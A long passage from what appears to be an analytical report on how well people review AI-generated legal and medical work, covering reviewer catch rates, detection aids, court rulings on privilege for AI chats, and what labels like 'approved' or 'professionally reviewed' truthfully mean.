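Charlotin's list is evidence that many filers do not look up their citations at all, but it can't show what share of errors lawyers miss. It leaves out the invented citations that lawyers removed before filing and those that no court noticed, and some of the people on it had no lawyer. The number of cases would also rise if people used AI more. Requiring someone to open every cited case would help a great deal with unchecked citations, but it would not reveal a helpful case that the AI left out.

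### Deloitte's report and Cigna's denials

Large firms with several layers of review have also missed invented sources. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte, one of the four biggest accounting and consulting firms. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, alerted the media to the errors. The department published a corrected version in October.

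Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department's staff caught the errors before publication. Rudge knew the field, so he could probably spot a nonexistent paper much more easily than a manager checking the prose.

In the Cigna case, doctors may hardly have reviewed the claims at all. According to ProPublica's figures, they spent about 100 hours in total on the claims they denied over two months. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. The figures do not show how many denials were wrong.

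Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 over the process, called PxDx. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal law on employee benefits. In 2025, a federal judge let part of the case proceed, partly because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was needed, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. In August 2026, the two sides asked for more time to take evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the patients file their request for a class action by 29 October 2026, and notes that trial is set for 30 November 2027 and that a similar case is under way in Connecticut.

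### When the AI improves and the reviewers relax

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their experiment may have become less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers could become worse at catching errors as AI improves. The experiment did not vary the share of faulty drafts, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Suppose a legal aid network reviews 1,000 AI-written appeals, 5% of which contain a serious error. If the reviewers catch 60% of the 50 errors, 20 reach the agency. The network then buys a better model that makes serious errors in only 1% of appeals. The reviewers see so few errors that their catch rate falls to 30%. They catch 3 of the 10 errors, and 7 reach the agency.

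| Error rate | Serious errors in 1,000 drafts | Catch rate | Caught | Get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 3% | 30 | 30% | 9 | 21 |
| 1% | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 1% | 10 | No review | 0 | 10 |

Tenants are much safer with the better model, even though reviewers now catch only half as large a share of its errors. A smaller improvement in the model would not have helped. With a 3% error rate and equally relaxed reviewers, 21 errors would go uncaught, one more than before. The starting catch rate of 60% may also be too high. Doctors in the patient-message experiment caught about a third of the errors, and at that rate reviewers would miss 33 of the original 50.

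At 20 minutes a draft, 1,000 reviews take about 333 hours, so the time spent per error caught rises from about 11 hours in the first case to 111 hours in the last reviewed one. In the same 333 hours, reviewers could do about 160 full checks of two hours each. If the network could identify 160 difficult appeals that contain half of the ten errors, and a full check catches 80% of them, it would catch four errors instead of three. However, this would leave the other 840 tenants with nobody checking their appeals, which Anthropic's policy would not allow.

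The network can't tell from the review log which situation it is in. If reviewers correct three appeals in 1,000, they may have caught three errors out of three or three out of ten. A manager who sees corrections fall from 30 to 3 might conclude that the AI has become ten times more reliable, when it is only five times more reliable and the reviewers have become careless. To tell the difference, the network has to know how many errors there were.

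### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. Evidence suggests that people cannot provide the required oversight. The policies still make faulty systems seem acceptable, which lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that often wrongly proposes stopping benefits. A caseworker has to approve each proposal but has time to read only a few files. When a tenant loses her benefits and then her home, the vendor can say its software only made a suggestion, and the agency can blame the caseworker for accepting it. Without the rule requiring a caseworker's approval, the agency might have had to defend the software itself, and perhaps would not have bought it.

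Defenders of human review usually reply that token review is a reason to demand better review. An article in Prospect, written when the British government was considering removing the country's version of Article 22, argued that the law should require genuine human oversight and treat rubber-stamped decisions as fully automated. Even poor reviewers can be better than none, as in the example above, where relaxed reviewers saved three tenants from serious errors.

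Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if this justification was then approved through a democratic public review. People who favour better design could accept most of this. They disagree with him mainly about timing, since they might let an agency start using a system and improve its review as problems appear. For benefit refusals, Green's order is safer because tenants are the ones harmed by mistakes while the agency learns. It makes less sense for a tool that corrects grammar, where a public approval process would cost more than the errors.

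New York judges may adopt a model rule under which anyone who files a document written with AI must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and carefully review the document. The filer's signature certifies that the review took place. The rule also applies to people without a lawyer, who are the least able to test a tool. Williams argues that courts rely on training, checklists and signatures because there is no adequate evidence on how often the tools fail at particular legal tasks or how easy the failures are to catch. He wants computer scientists to supply shared measures of error and ways for legal organisations to test tools on private files.

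### Designs that may improve detection

#### Warnings from other AI models

Of the ways to help reviewers catch AI errors, warnings have the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was based on ratings from three AI models from different families. Doctors who saw these warnings did better on the cases, scoring 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

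Because the researchers assigned the doctors at random, the warnings probably caused the improvement. But the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the general accuracy figure. Inserted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. If all the models misunderstand the same rule about appeal deadlines, the light will be green despite the error.

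Automatic citation checkers give lawyers a similar kind of warning. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with inserted citation errors. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search for sources, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten alarms were false, and lawyers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. All the models also struggled with subtle errors, though models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

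#### Links to sources

Links let a reviewer check a claim quickly, but they can also make a wrong claim more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

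Doctors gave up a correct answer much more often when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI's error, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. No group saw the AI's answers without sources, so the experiment also does not show how much of the improvement came from the links.

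Still, the AI's answer was right 92.9% of the time where most of the doctors judged that at least one source supported it, compared with 65.8% where they found no support. A reviewer should therefore treat missing support as a warning, but should not take a supportive source as proof. In the tenant's case, the AI could link to a letter in which the agency said that she never reported her income. That letter would support the AI's summary, but the June letter shows that the agency was wrong.

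Legal research tools that retrieve real sources have the same weakness. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in tools that are now several generations old.

#### Explanations, visible steps and silence

An explanation of the AI's reasoning does not necessarily help a reviewer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures meant to explain the advice did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

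Showing reviewers what the AI did may be more useful than having it justify its answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI agent whose tool use doctors could check with a model that displayed only its reasoning. Doctors made fewer errors with the agent, where an error meant either trusting a wrong answer or distrusting a right one. But they were ranking outputs, not treating patients, and the two systems differed in more than what they displayed.

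An AI can also withhold its answer when it is unsure, so that the reviewer has nothing to copy. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped overall but led people to miss more of the cases they were supposed to detect. Withholding answers may therefore suit a tool that sorts routine paperwork better than one that looks for cancer or urgent appeals.

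#### Second readers

Adding a second reviewer can help less than the reviewers' individual catch rates suggest, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose an AI draft has 50 errors and two reviewers each catch 60% of them. If they miss errors independently of each other, they catch 84% together, and 8 errors remain instead of the 20 that one reviewer would leave. But if 30 of the errors are visible in the draft and the other 20 are omissions, two reviewers who read only the draft might both find the same 30, in which case the second adds nothing.

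A second reader is more useful when given a different task from the first. One adviser could check the AI's draft while the other reads the file and lists the strongest grounds for appeal without seeing the draft. The Swedish breast-screening trial supports concentrating second readers on difficult cases, but it is a limited guide to appeals because both radiologists see the whole image, while a lawyer who reads a draft may not see the file.

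#### Planted errors

The experiments by Biro and Qazi show that planted errors can measure how well people review. An office could test its own staff this way by adding known errors to copies of closed files and mixing those copies with current work. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for that kind of error is probably between 46% and 74%. The office can then estimate how many real errors they miss, which it can't learn from its log of corrections.

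The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Misspelt names are easy to spot and would make reviewers look better than they are, so the office should also omit important correspondence and cite real cases for points they don't support. It also needs a reliable way to stop the altered documents from reaching a client. Regular planted errors might keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find, but none of the trials described above tested this in everyday work.

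#### Workload limits

No trial cited here compared reviewers with different workloads, so there is no tested limit on how many drafts one person can safely review in a day. More time alone is unlikely to be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had over 12 minutes a case and still followed bad advice. But reviewers do need enough time to check each draft, and an adviser who needs more than two hours to check a 60-page appeal can check at most three in an eight-hour day.

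Employers may set much higher targets because they bought the AI to save time. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save. If a clinic has already reduced the time for answering messages, its doctors will be tempted to send drafts they would otherwise rewrite. The clinic could find a safer workload limit by giving doctors files with planted errors at several workloads and checking where the share of errors they catch starts to fall.

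## When a document may be called privileged

Privilege lets a person withhold a document from an opponent, an investigator or a court. It depends on who wrote to whom, for what purpose, and who else saw the document. Editing can correct a wrong date in an AI draft, but it can't make the draft privileged. If a personnel manager has AI summarise complaints about a supervisor, the heading "privileged and confidential" doesn't make the summary privileged, whether the manager or the AI adds it. An email asking the company's lawyer whether the company must investigate can be privileged without a heading.

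### Two protections with different tests

US law has two protections that people often call "privilege". The first, attorney-client privilege, has three elements, as Rakoff explained in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). There must be a communication:

1. between a client and their lawyer,
2. that they intend to keep confidential and do keep confidential,
3. for the purpose of obtaining or giving legal advice.

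Judges interpret these elements narrowly because privilege keeps relevant evidence out of the case.

A separate test applies to work product, which is material someone prepares because they expect litigation, such as a chronology for a trial, even if they never send it to a lawyer. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) protects this material when it is prepared by or for a party or the party's representative. The rule gives extra protection to the opinions and legal theories of a lawyer or other representative.

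People also lose the two protections in different ways. Telling an outsider what a lawyer advised usually ends attorney-client privilege, and the loss can extend to everything the client and lawyer said on the subject, according to the New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*. Work product usually stays protected unless the adversary receives it or the disclosure makes it much more likely that the adversary will. A tenant who shows a neighbour her lawyer's letter may therefore lose the privilege, but a chronology for her trial would probably stay protected if she showed him that.

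### The 31 documents in Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. He had lawyers, but without any suggestion from them he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make. FBI agents who searched his home that November seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

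Heppner's lawyers listed the documents in a privilege log, which records what a party is withholding and why. National Law Review's *The Intersection of AI and Attorney-Client Privilege* reports that the lawyers described them as AI-generated analysis "conveying facts to counsel" so that he could get legal advice. This wording closely follows the legal test. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until Judge Jed Rakoff had ruled.

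Rakoff ruled against Heppner in February 2026 on every ground:

- Lawyer and client: Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough by itself to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege.
- Confidentiality: Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to others, including government regulators.
- Legal advice: Rakoff thought this was perhaps a closer question, because the lawyers said Heppner had used Claude in order to talk to them. But he had acted on his own, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.
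- Work product: the lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them. They conceded that the documents affected their later strategy but did not reflect it when Heppner created them.

Heppner had also sent the documents to his lawyers, but a document that is unprotected in the client's hands stays unprotected when the lawyer receives it. His lawyers added that some of the documents contained information they had given him. Rakoff answered that Heppner had waived any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This part of the ruling should worry clients most, because under it, pasting a lawyer's letter into a chatbot could expose advice that was privileged until then.

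Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. He cited a line of cases going back to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which an accountant helped a lawyer advise a client. He did not decide the question, and a lawyer's direction would not have changed Anthropic's privacy policy.

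A jury convicted Heppner in May 2026, Eslinger reported in *Ex-Beneficient CEO Convicted In $150M Shell Co. Fraud*.

### Other courts divide

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, federal magistrate judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, who was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer, had used ChatGPT to help prepare her filings. Patti denied the defendants' request for everything about her use of AI, including prompts and activity logs. He reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one did not disclose her thinking to an adversary. He wrote that the defendants' theory would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment". He also declined to make her produce a privilege log, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative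 AI*.

Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, followed Warner in another discrimination case where the plaintiff represented himself. She found that Heppner did not control the result, first because it was a criminal case, whereas the civil rule expressly protects material prepared by a party. Second, Heppner himself had acted apart from his lawyer, while a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. On confidentiality, she concluded that people do not give up their privacy just by passing information through a company's system, and compared this to using Gmail, where Google can read users' messages.

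The plaintiff still had to name his AI tool. He had claimed that its name would reveal his strategy but had not explained how, and the defendant needed to know where its confidential information had gone. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from putting confidential information into AI unless the provider's contract prohibited training on it, allowed the provider to share it only where essential to the service, and required the provider to delete it on request. The plaintiff could therefore keep his own notes private but could not put the company's personnel files into an ordinary chatbot account.

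In *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, a dispute over the sale of a Boston gas station, Earl Shealy received a letter accusing him of default and forwarded it to his romantic partner, Debbi Fields. She uploaded the documents to ChatGPT and sent him the reply it generated. Shealy's lawyer was not involved. In June 2026, Judge Debra Squires-Lee ordered Shealy to hand over the material. She held that a romantic partner's AI queries and the AI's answers are not work product unless a lawyer directs them, according to Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026).

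A Texas business court protected ChatGPT conversations by someone on the side of a company represented by counsel. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately, then ruled that a non-lawyer's chats in anticipation of litigation can be work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).

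| Case (2026) | Who used the AI | Did that side have a lawyer? | Work product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner (federal, Michigan, February) | The plaintiff | No | Yes |
| Heppner (federal, New York, February) | The defendant | Yes | No |
| Morgan (federal, Colorado, March) | The plaintiff | No | Yes, except the tool's name |
| Tate (state, Texas, June) | A non-lawyer | Yes | Yes, if prepared for litigation |
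| Shealy (state, Massachusetts, June) | The plaintiff's partner | Yes | No |

Whether the person had a lawyer explains most of these results, but not the one in Tate. The idea that AI is a tool explains less than it seems to, because Patti and Squires-Lee drew different conclusions from it. Patti protected the plaintiff's material, reasoning that nobody discloses a secret to a tool. Squires-Lee wrote that AI "is a tool, not a person", and concluded that its output reveals no lawyer's thinking and so does not deserve the extra protection for opinions.

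A client could lose some protection by hiring a lawyer. Suppose a tenant sues over her stopped benefit and uses a chatbot to list the weak points in her case. Under Morgan, the list is protected while she represents herself. If a legal aid lawyer then takes the case and she makes another list without asking the lawyer, a judge who extended Shealy could order her to hand over the second one. Rakoff answers that the doctrine exists to give lawyers privacy to prepare, and that a client with a lawyer can ask first. Few clients would know that they need to ask before using a chatbot this way.

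None of the rulings that favoured the AI user found attorney-client privilege. Warner, for example, concerned only work product. Even the plaintiffs who won would have been wrong to label their chats "attorney-client privileged", though "prepared for litigation" would have been accurate.

Higher courts have not yet resolved the split. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer's late October overview, *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026), describes the rulings as narrow and largely made by trial courts. Another trial court can choose either approach. In June, for example, a New York state judge found Morgan's reasoning persuasive in *Assini v. Hayward*, Mondaq reports.

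### Public AI tools in England

English lawyers call the rule legal professional privilege, and it also requires confidentiality. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, considered AI in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a case reported in 2026, after lawyers had submitted invented citations. One solicitor admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT. The judges wrote that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain", breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. According to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*, Judge Fiona Lindsley added that closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot can summarise documents without these risks.

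Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* reports that this was the first time an English court or tribunal had commented directly on the question. But the tribunal did not decide that any particular document had lost its privilege, and its view does not bind the High Court.

The tribunal's description of the technology is also doubtful. A document uploaded to ChatGPT does not appear on a web page for others to find. The New York City Bar Association explains that a model is very unlikely to memorise a single user's text in a form another user could retrieve. The greater risk is the provider's stored record of the chat. Anthropic may keep consumer conversations for up to five years unless the user opts out of training, and in 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted. An opponent might obtain such a record, but that would be a much smaller disclosure than publication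 to the world.

The Chancellor of the High Court, the judge who heads its Chancery Division, was more cautious in a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). He said there may be more to say about what happens to information in public systems, but warned that nobody can assume it stays confidential. He found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of a secure system to help advise a client could affect the client's privilege, since lawyers already consult textbooks.

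A separate High Court ruling might help a company whose employees use a secure AI tool to prepare questions for its lawyers. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Charting New Waters* (2026), the judge held that privilege can cover documents created within the group of employees who deal with the lawyers, if the documents' dominant purpose is to seek or receive legal advice. The case did not concern AI, but under this test an internal note can be privileged even if no lawyer wrote or received it.

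### What enterprise terms leave undecided

Businesses often buy AI under contracts that forbid the provider from training on their data and limit how long it can keep that data. These terms answer much of Rakoff's objection about confidentiality. But they do not supply a lawyer or a legal purpose, and Gunderson Dettmer warns that they do not by themselves create privilege or work-product protection.

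Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* explains when the privilege covers an outside helper, such as an accountant or translator, under Kovel. The helper must assist the lawyer in giving legal advice, work under the lawyer's supervision, and have a duty of confidentiality. Suppose a hospital's personnel manager asks the hospital's enterprise chatbot whether she can lawfully dismiss a nurse. The contract may keep her question confidential, but no lawyer is involved. A claim of privilege would be much stronger if the hospital's lawyer had asked her to use the chatbot to organise the nurse's timesheets so that the lawyer could advise on the dismissal.

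By June 2026 no court had decided whether enterprise terms change the result, the New York City Bar Association reported. A judge would have to settle several points:

- Whether software can be a lawyer's agent at all. The accountant in Kovel was a person who could owe duties and testify. Rakoff wrote only that the comparison was arguable.
- How much direction is enough. A lawyer's instruction for one task is good evidence. A standing memo declaring that all employees use AI "at the direction of counsel" is closer to another heading, and a judge would probably give it little weight.
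- Which contracts count. A personal subscription usually lacks the guarantees in an enterprise contract, even though the user pays for it. Enterprise providers may also keep data for a short time. Anthropic's standard period for software that connects directly to its models was seven days in September 2025, unless the customer arranged for immediate deletion.

AI agents make confidentiality harder to keep because they can open files and send messages by themselves. An agent with access to a lawyer's inbox might forward a client's letter to an outside service while carrying out an innocent instruction, and the contract with the AI provider would not undo that disclosure.

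On 2 December 2026, a magistrate judge in Kansas held that giving an AI agent access to a folder counted as submitting the files in it (Robinson, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, 2026). Alan Tillman, who was defending himself without a lawyer against a trademark claim by Airbnb, had given OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge found that he had violated a court order requiring him to certify specific safeguards in writing before submitting the files. The ruling concerned that order, not privilege, but a judge could apply the same reasoning to a folder of lawyers' letters.

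### The cost of a wrong label

People write more freely in a document labeled privileged. A factory manager who believes her chat is privileged may type that the company should have repaired a machine in March. If a worker is injured in May and sues, his lawyers can ask for that chat much as they would an email, according to National Law Review's *Every Prompt Leaves a Record*. Gunderson Dettmer notes that lawyers have already quoted companies' AI chats in court as evidence of knowledge, motive and intent. Deleting the chat once the company expects a lawsuit could weaken its position, because it may have a duty to preserve relevant records.

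The false label can also hurt the other side. If the factory withholds the chat and nobody challenges the claim of privilege, the worker may accept a low settlement without learning that the manager knew about the machine. If he challenges it and wins, the company will have paid lawyers to defend a bad claim, and the judge may be more sceptical of the rest of its log. Shealy sent his opponents redacted correspondence with Fields and had to produce the full version after they went to court.

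If a company doesn't recognise and label a lawyer's advice in a large set of emails, it may hand the advice to its opponent. Under the rules of evidence, the company is more likely to be able to limit the damage if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake, so it needs to be able to show how it checked.

### AI flags, a lawyer determines

Baker Botts' *Are Your Conversations With Claude Discoverable?* (2026) describes how lawyers already use AI to filter large collections of documents before sending them to the other side. AI is well suited to finding documents that might be privileged, because it can look for lawyers' names, requests for advice and mentions of an expected lawsuit. The accurate label for such a document is "possibly privileged, awaiting a lawyer's decision".

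The lawyer then has to decide, because the text often lacks the facts that matter. An email copied to the company's lawyer may only be about lunch, and an unsigned list of questions may be a client's notes for a meeting with her lawyer. A client may also have forwarded a letter of advice to a business partner, which no one could tell from the letter itself.

Suppose a company has 20,000 emails, of which 1,000 are privileged. The AI flags 1,500, including 950 of the privileged ones. A lawyer reads the 1,500 and releases the 550 that the AI flagged wrongly. That leaves 50 privileged emails among the 18,500 that nobody has read. If the lawyer checks a random 500 of those, the sample has about a one in four chance of containing none of the 50. She should therefore also search the unflagged emails for the name and address of every lawyer who advised the company, including any who used a personal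 account.

For each document she withholds, the lawyer should record the ground at the time, while people still remember the facts:

1. Which protection she is claiming, attorney-client privilege or work product.
2. Who wrote the document and who received it, with their roles.
3. Its purpose, and for work product, which lawsuit they expected and since when.
4. Who else has had access to it.
5. If someone used AI, who asked them to, which tool and account they used, and what its terms were on that date.

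Providers change their terms, so the New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to show the court the terms that applied when the person used the tool. The person claiming the protection must also prove that it applies, which is why the plaintiff in Morgan lost his claim to protect the name of his tool. Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court* (2026) similarly finds that the Tate ruling requires meaningful transparency from the party who wants protection.

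A useful log entry might read: "Email from the personnel director to the company's lawyer, 3 June, asking whether the company may dismiss an employee. Attorney-client privilege." AI can draft such entries from the email, but the lawyer has to confirm them. Heppner's entry was better worded than many, but the claim failed because of facts that no rewording could change. A claim can also fail later because of how someone uses the material, as when a judge ordered disclosure of the prompts used to select an expert witness's documents.

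In a legal aid office, an adviser who is not a lawyer can collect this information, but the supervising lawyer should decide whether the document is privileged. The office should also tell each client at the first meeting not to discuss the case with a chatbot unless the lawyer has asked them to. This brief warning might have prevented Heppner's dispute.

### Should there be an AI privilege?

The case for a new privilege starts from the fact that people now get legal help from AI. The Chancellor asked ChatGPT about a builder who had broken his window. ChatGPT explained the law of negligence and contract, then asked for details to judge the strength of his case. If a lawyer had written the same answers, the whole exchange would have been privileged. One justification for privilege, the Chancellor noted, is that it is fair to hold people to the law only if they can find out what it is. People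 who cannot afford a lawyer need a way to find out at least as much as those who can.

Candour is another reason. Dominguez Braswell observed that chatbots encourage people to confide in a way that search engines do not. A tenant who fears that the agency will read her chats may leave out the week of unreported work that decides her case, and so get useless advice.

The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quoted, argues against an AI privilege. He writes that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. Courts have been reluctant to extend privilege even to human advisers. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court refused to extend it to tax accountants. Patent agents in Britain gained it through an Act of Parliament after an attempt to get it from the courts failed.

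A broad AI privilege would also hide a lot of evidence. Employees use AI for ordinary work, and a company could keep its plans out of court by having staff discuss them with a chatbot. Limiting the privilege to legal questions would help only a little, since a manager could add "is this legal?" to any message.

Some critics of the Heppner ruling think no new privilege is necessary. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, argue that Rakoff wrongly treated Claude as the other party to a conversation and should have asked whether the information was already protected and whether processing it with software waived that protection. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's approach. McCormack and Klapper have the better argument about a lawyer's letter that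 a client pastes into a chatbot, because storing the same letter in an online email account does not normally waive privilege. Their argument is weaker for Heppner's reports, which contained new analysis that no lawyer had requested.

Lawmakers could protect people without lawyers more narrowly, by adding the result in Morgan to the work-product rules and extending it to clients who prepare for their own case without being told to. This would cover the tenant's list of weak points but not the factory manager's message about the machine, which she wrote before anyone expected a lawsuit. It also would not protect a person who asks a chatbot about her rights when no dispute is expected. Only a legislature could give her a privilege, and in return it could require the provider to keep the conversation confidential.

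## When a document may be called approved or professionally reviewed

Unlike "privileged", the labels "approved" and "professionally reviewed" describe something a person did. Labelling the tenant's appeal "professionally reviewed" is false if no qualified person read it, even if every sentence in it is correct. The label is still true if an adviser checked the appeal carefully but missed a mistake.

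### Robo-signing

Around 2010, American mortgage companies got into trouble for signing documents without reviewing them. In many states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a written statement that someone swears to from their own knowledge. After the housing crash, lenders needed so many affidavits that some employees did little except sign them. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one a minute. He compared some figures with a computer record but did not read the rest of each affidavit or the attached papers. This practice became known as robo-signing.

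In late 2010, GMAC, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America suspended foreclosures in many states. The next year, Maine's highest court called one of Stephan's affidavits "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice". In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

The companies said that the information in the affidavits was mostly accurate. Federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. They also found some foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was keeping up with a trial repayment plan. But the main charge holds even if the information was accurate, because a person who signs an affidavit also swears that they know the facts, and Stephan did not know them.

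A caseworker who approves AI-written refusals at a rate of one a minute makes a similar false statement, though not under oath. Software can make the falsehood harder to detect. A log entry such as "approved, J. Smith, 10:42" proves only that someone using that account clicked a button, yet it looks more reliable than a scrawled signature. Robo-signing came to light partly because homeowners' lawyers questioned the signers about what they had read.

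### Engineers, brokers and programmers

*Digital Seals*, a guide to Colorado's engineering rules, distinguishes the seal from the act of sealing. The seal is a stamp with the professional's name and licence number. Sealing means applying the stamp, a signature and the date to a final document. Software can copy the stamp, but only an engineer in "responsible charge" of the work may seal the document.

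The National Society of Professional Engineers' (NSPE) *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* says that an engineer in responsible charge must take an active part from conception to completion, and must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Looking over finished drawings is not enough. Training slides from the North Carolina Department of Transportation (NCDOT, 2026) add that the engineer must have the authority to change or reject the work and be able to answer questions about it.

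NSPE's ethics board applied this test to an engineer who used AI to draft a report on groundwater pollution and plans for changes to the site's infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing its main facts with journal articles, but only skimmed the plans before sealing them. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. The board held that using AI for the plans was acceptable but sealing them was unethical. It accepted the engineer's review of the report but objected that the engineer had uploaded the client's information without permission and left out technical citations. It found no general duty to tell the client about the AI, but advised engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

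Under a strict reading of NSPE's definition, an engineer who took no part in an AI design beforehand could not seal it, even after a thorough check. This makes sense for a bridge, where the rest of the design depends on an early assumption about the heaviest lorry, and a reviewer may not be able to see that assumption in the finished drawing. "Professionally reviewed" is a more modest claim than a seal, because the reviewer need only have examined the work, not directed it.

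Florida Administrative Code's *Chapter 61G15-23 · Seals* requires the index sheet for sealed calculations or specifications to give the name and licence number of each responsible engineer and identify any computer program used for the engineering.

Unlike the engineer, a supervisor who approves material at a US brokerage firm need not have taken part in writing it. Under Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's self-regulator, a principal (a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam) must approve most material before the firm uses it if it will go to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must keep a record of the principal's name and the approval date. A principal must therefore approve an AI-written newsletter for 5,000 customers before it goes out. An AI-written email to one customer generally needs no prior approval, though the firm must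 still supervise such correspondence.

Programmers tie approval to an exact version of the work. On GitHub, a service where teams store and review code, a team can block any change to its login system until a designated security engineer approves it. The author of a proposed change cannot approve it. Teams can also set GitHub to cancel an approval when someone adds code afterwards. But if one AI agent writes the change and another approves it, the change may be marked "approved" although no person has looked at it. A team that allows this should call the second step an automated check and use "approved" only when a person has approved the change.

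### Patient messages in California

A California law, AB 3030, gives review a direct legal effect. Since January 2025, it has applied to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on the screen throughout an online chat, and play at the start and end of an audio message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

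The disclaimer rules do not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The clinic does not have to label the message as reviewed, but a patient who knows the law can infer from the missing disclaimer that a provider either wrote the message or read it. If no provider read it, the clinic has broken the law by leaving out the disclaimer. The state's medical boards can act against doctors who violate the rules, and clinics and hospitals face separate enforcement under the state's health code.

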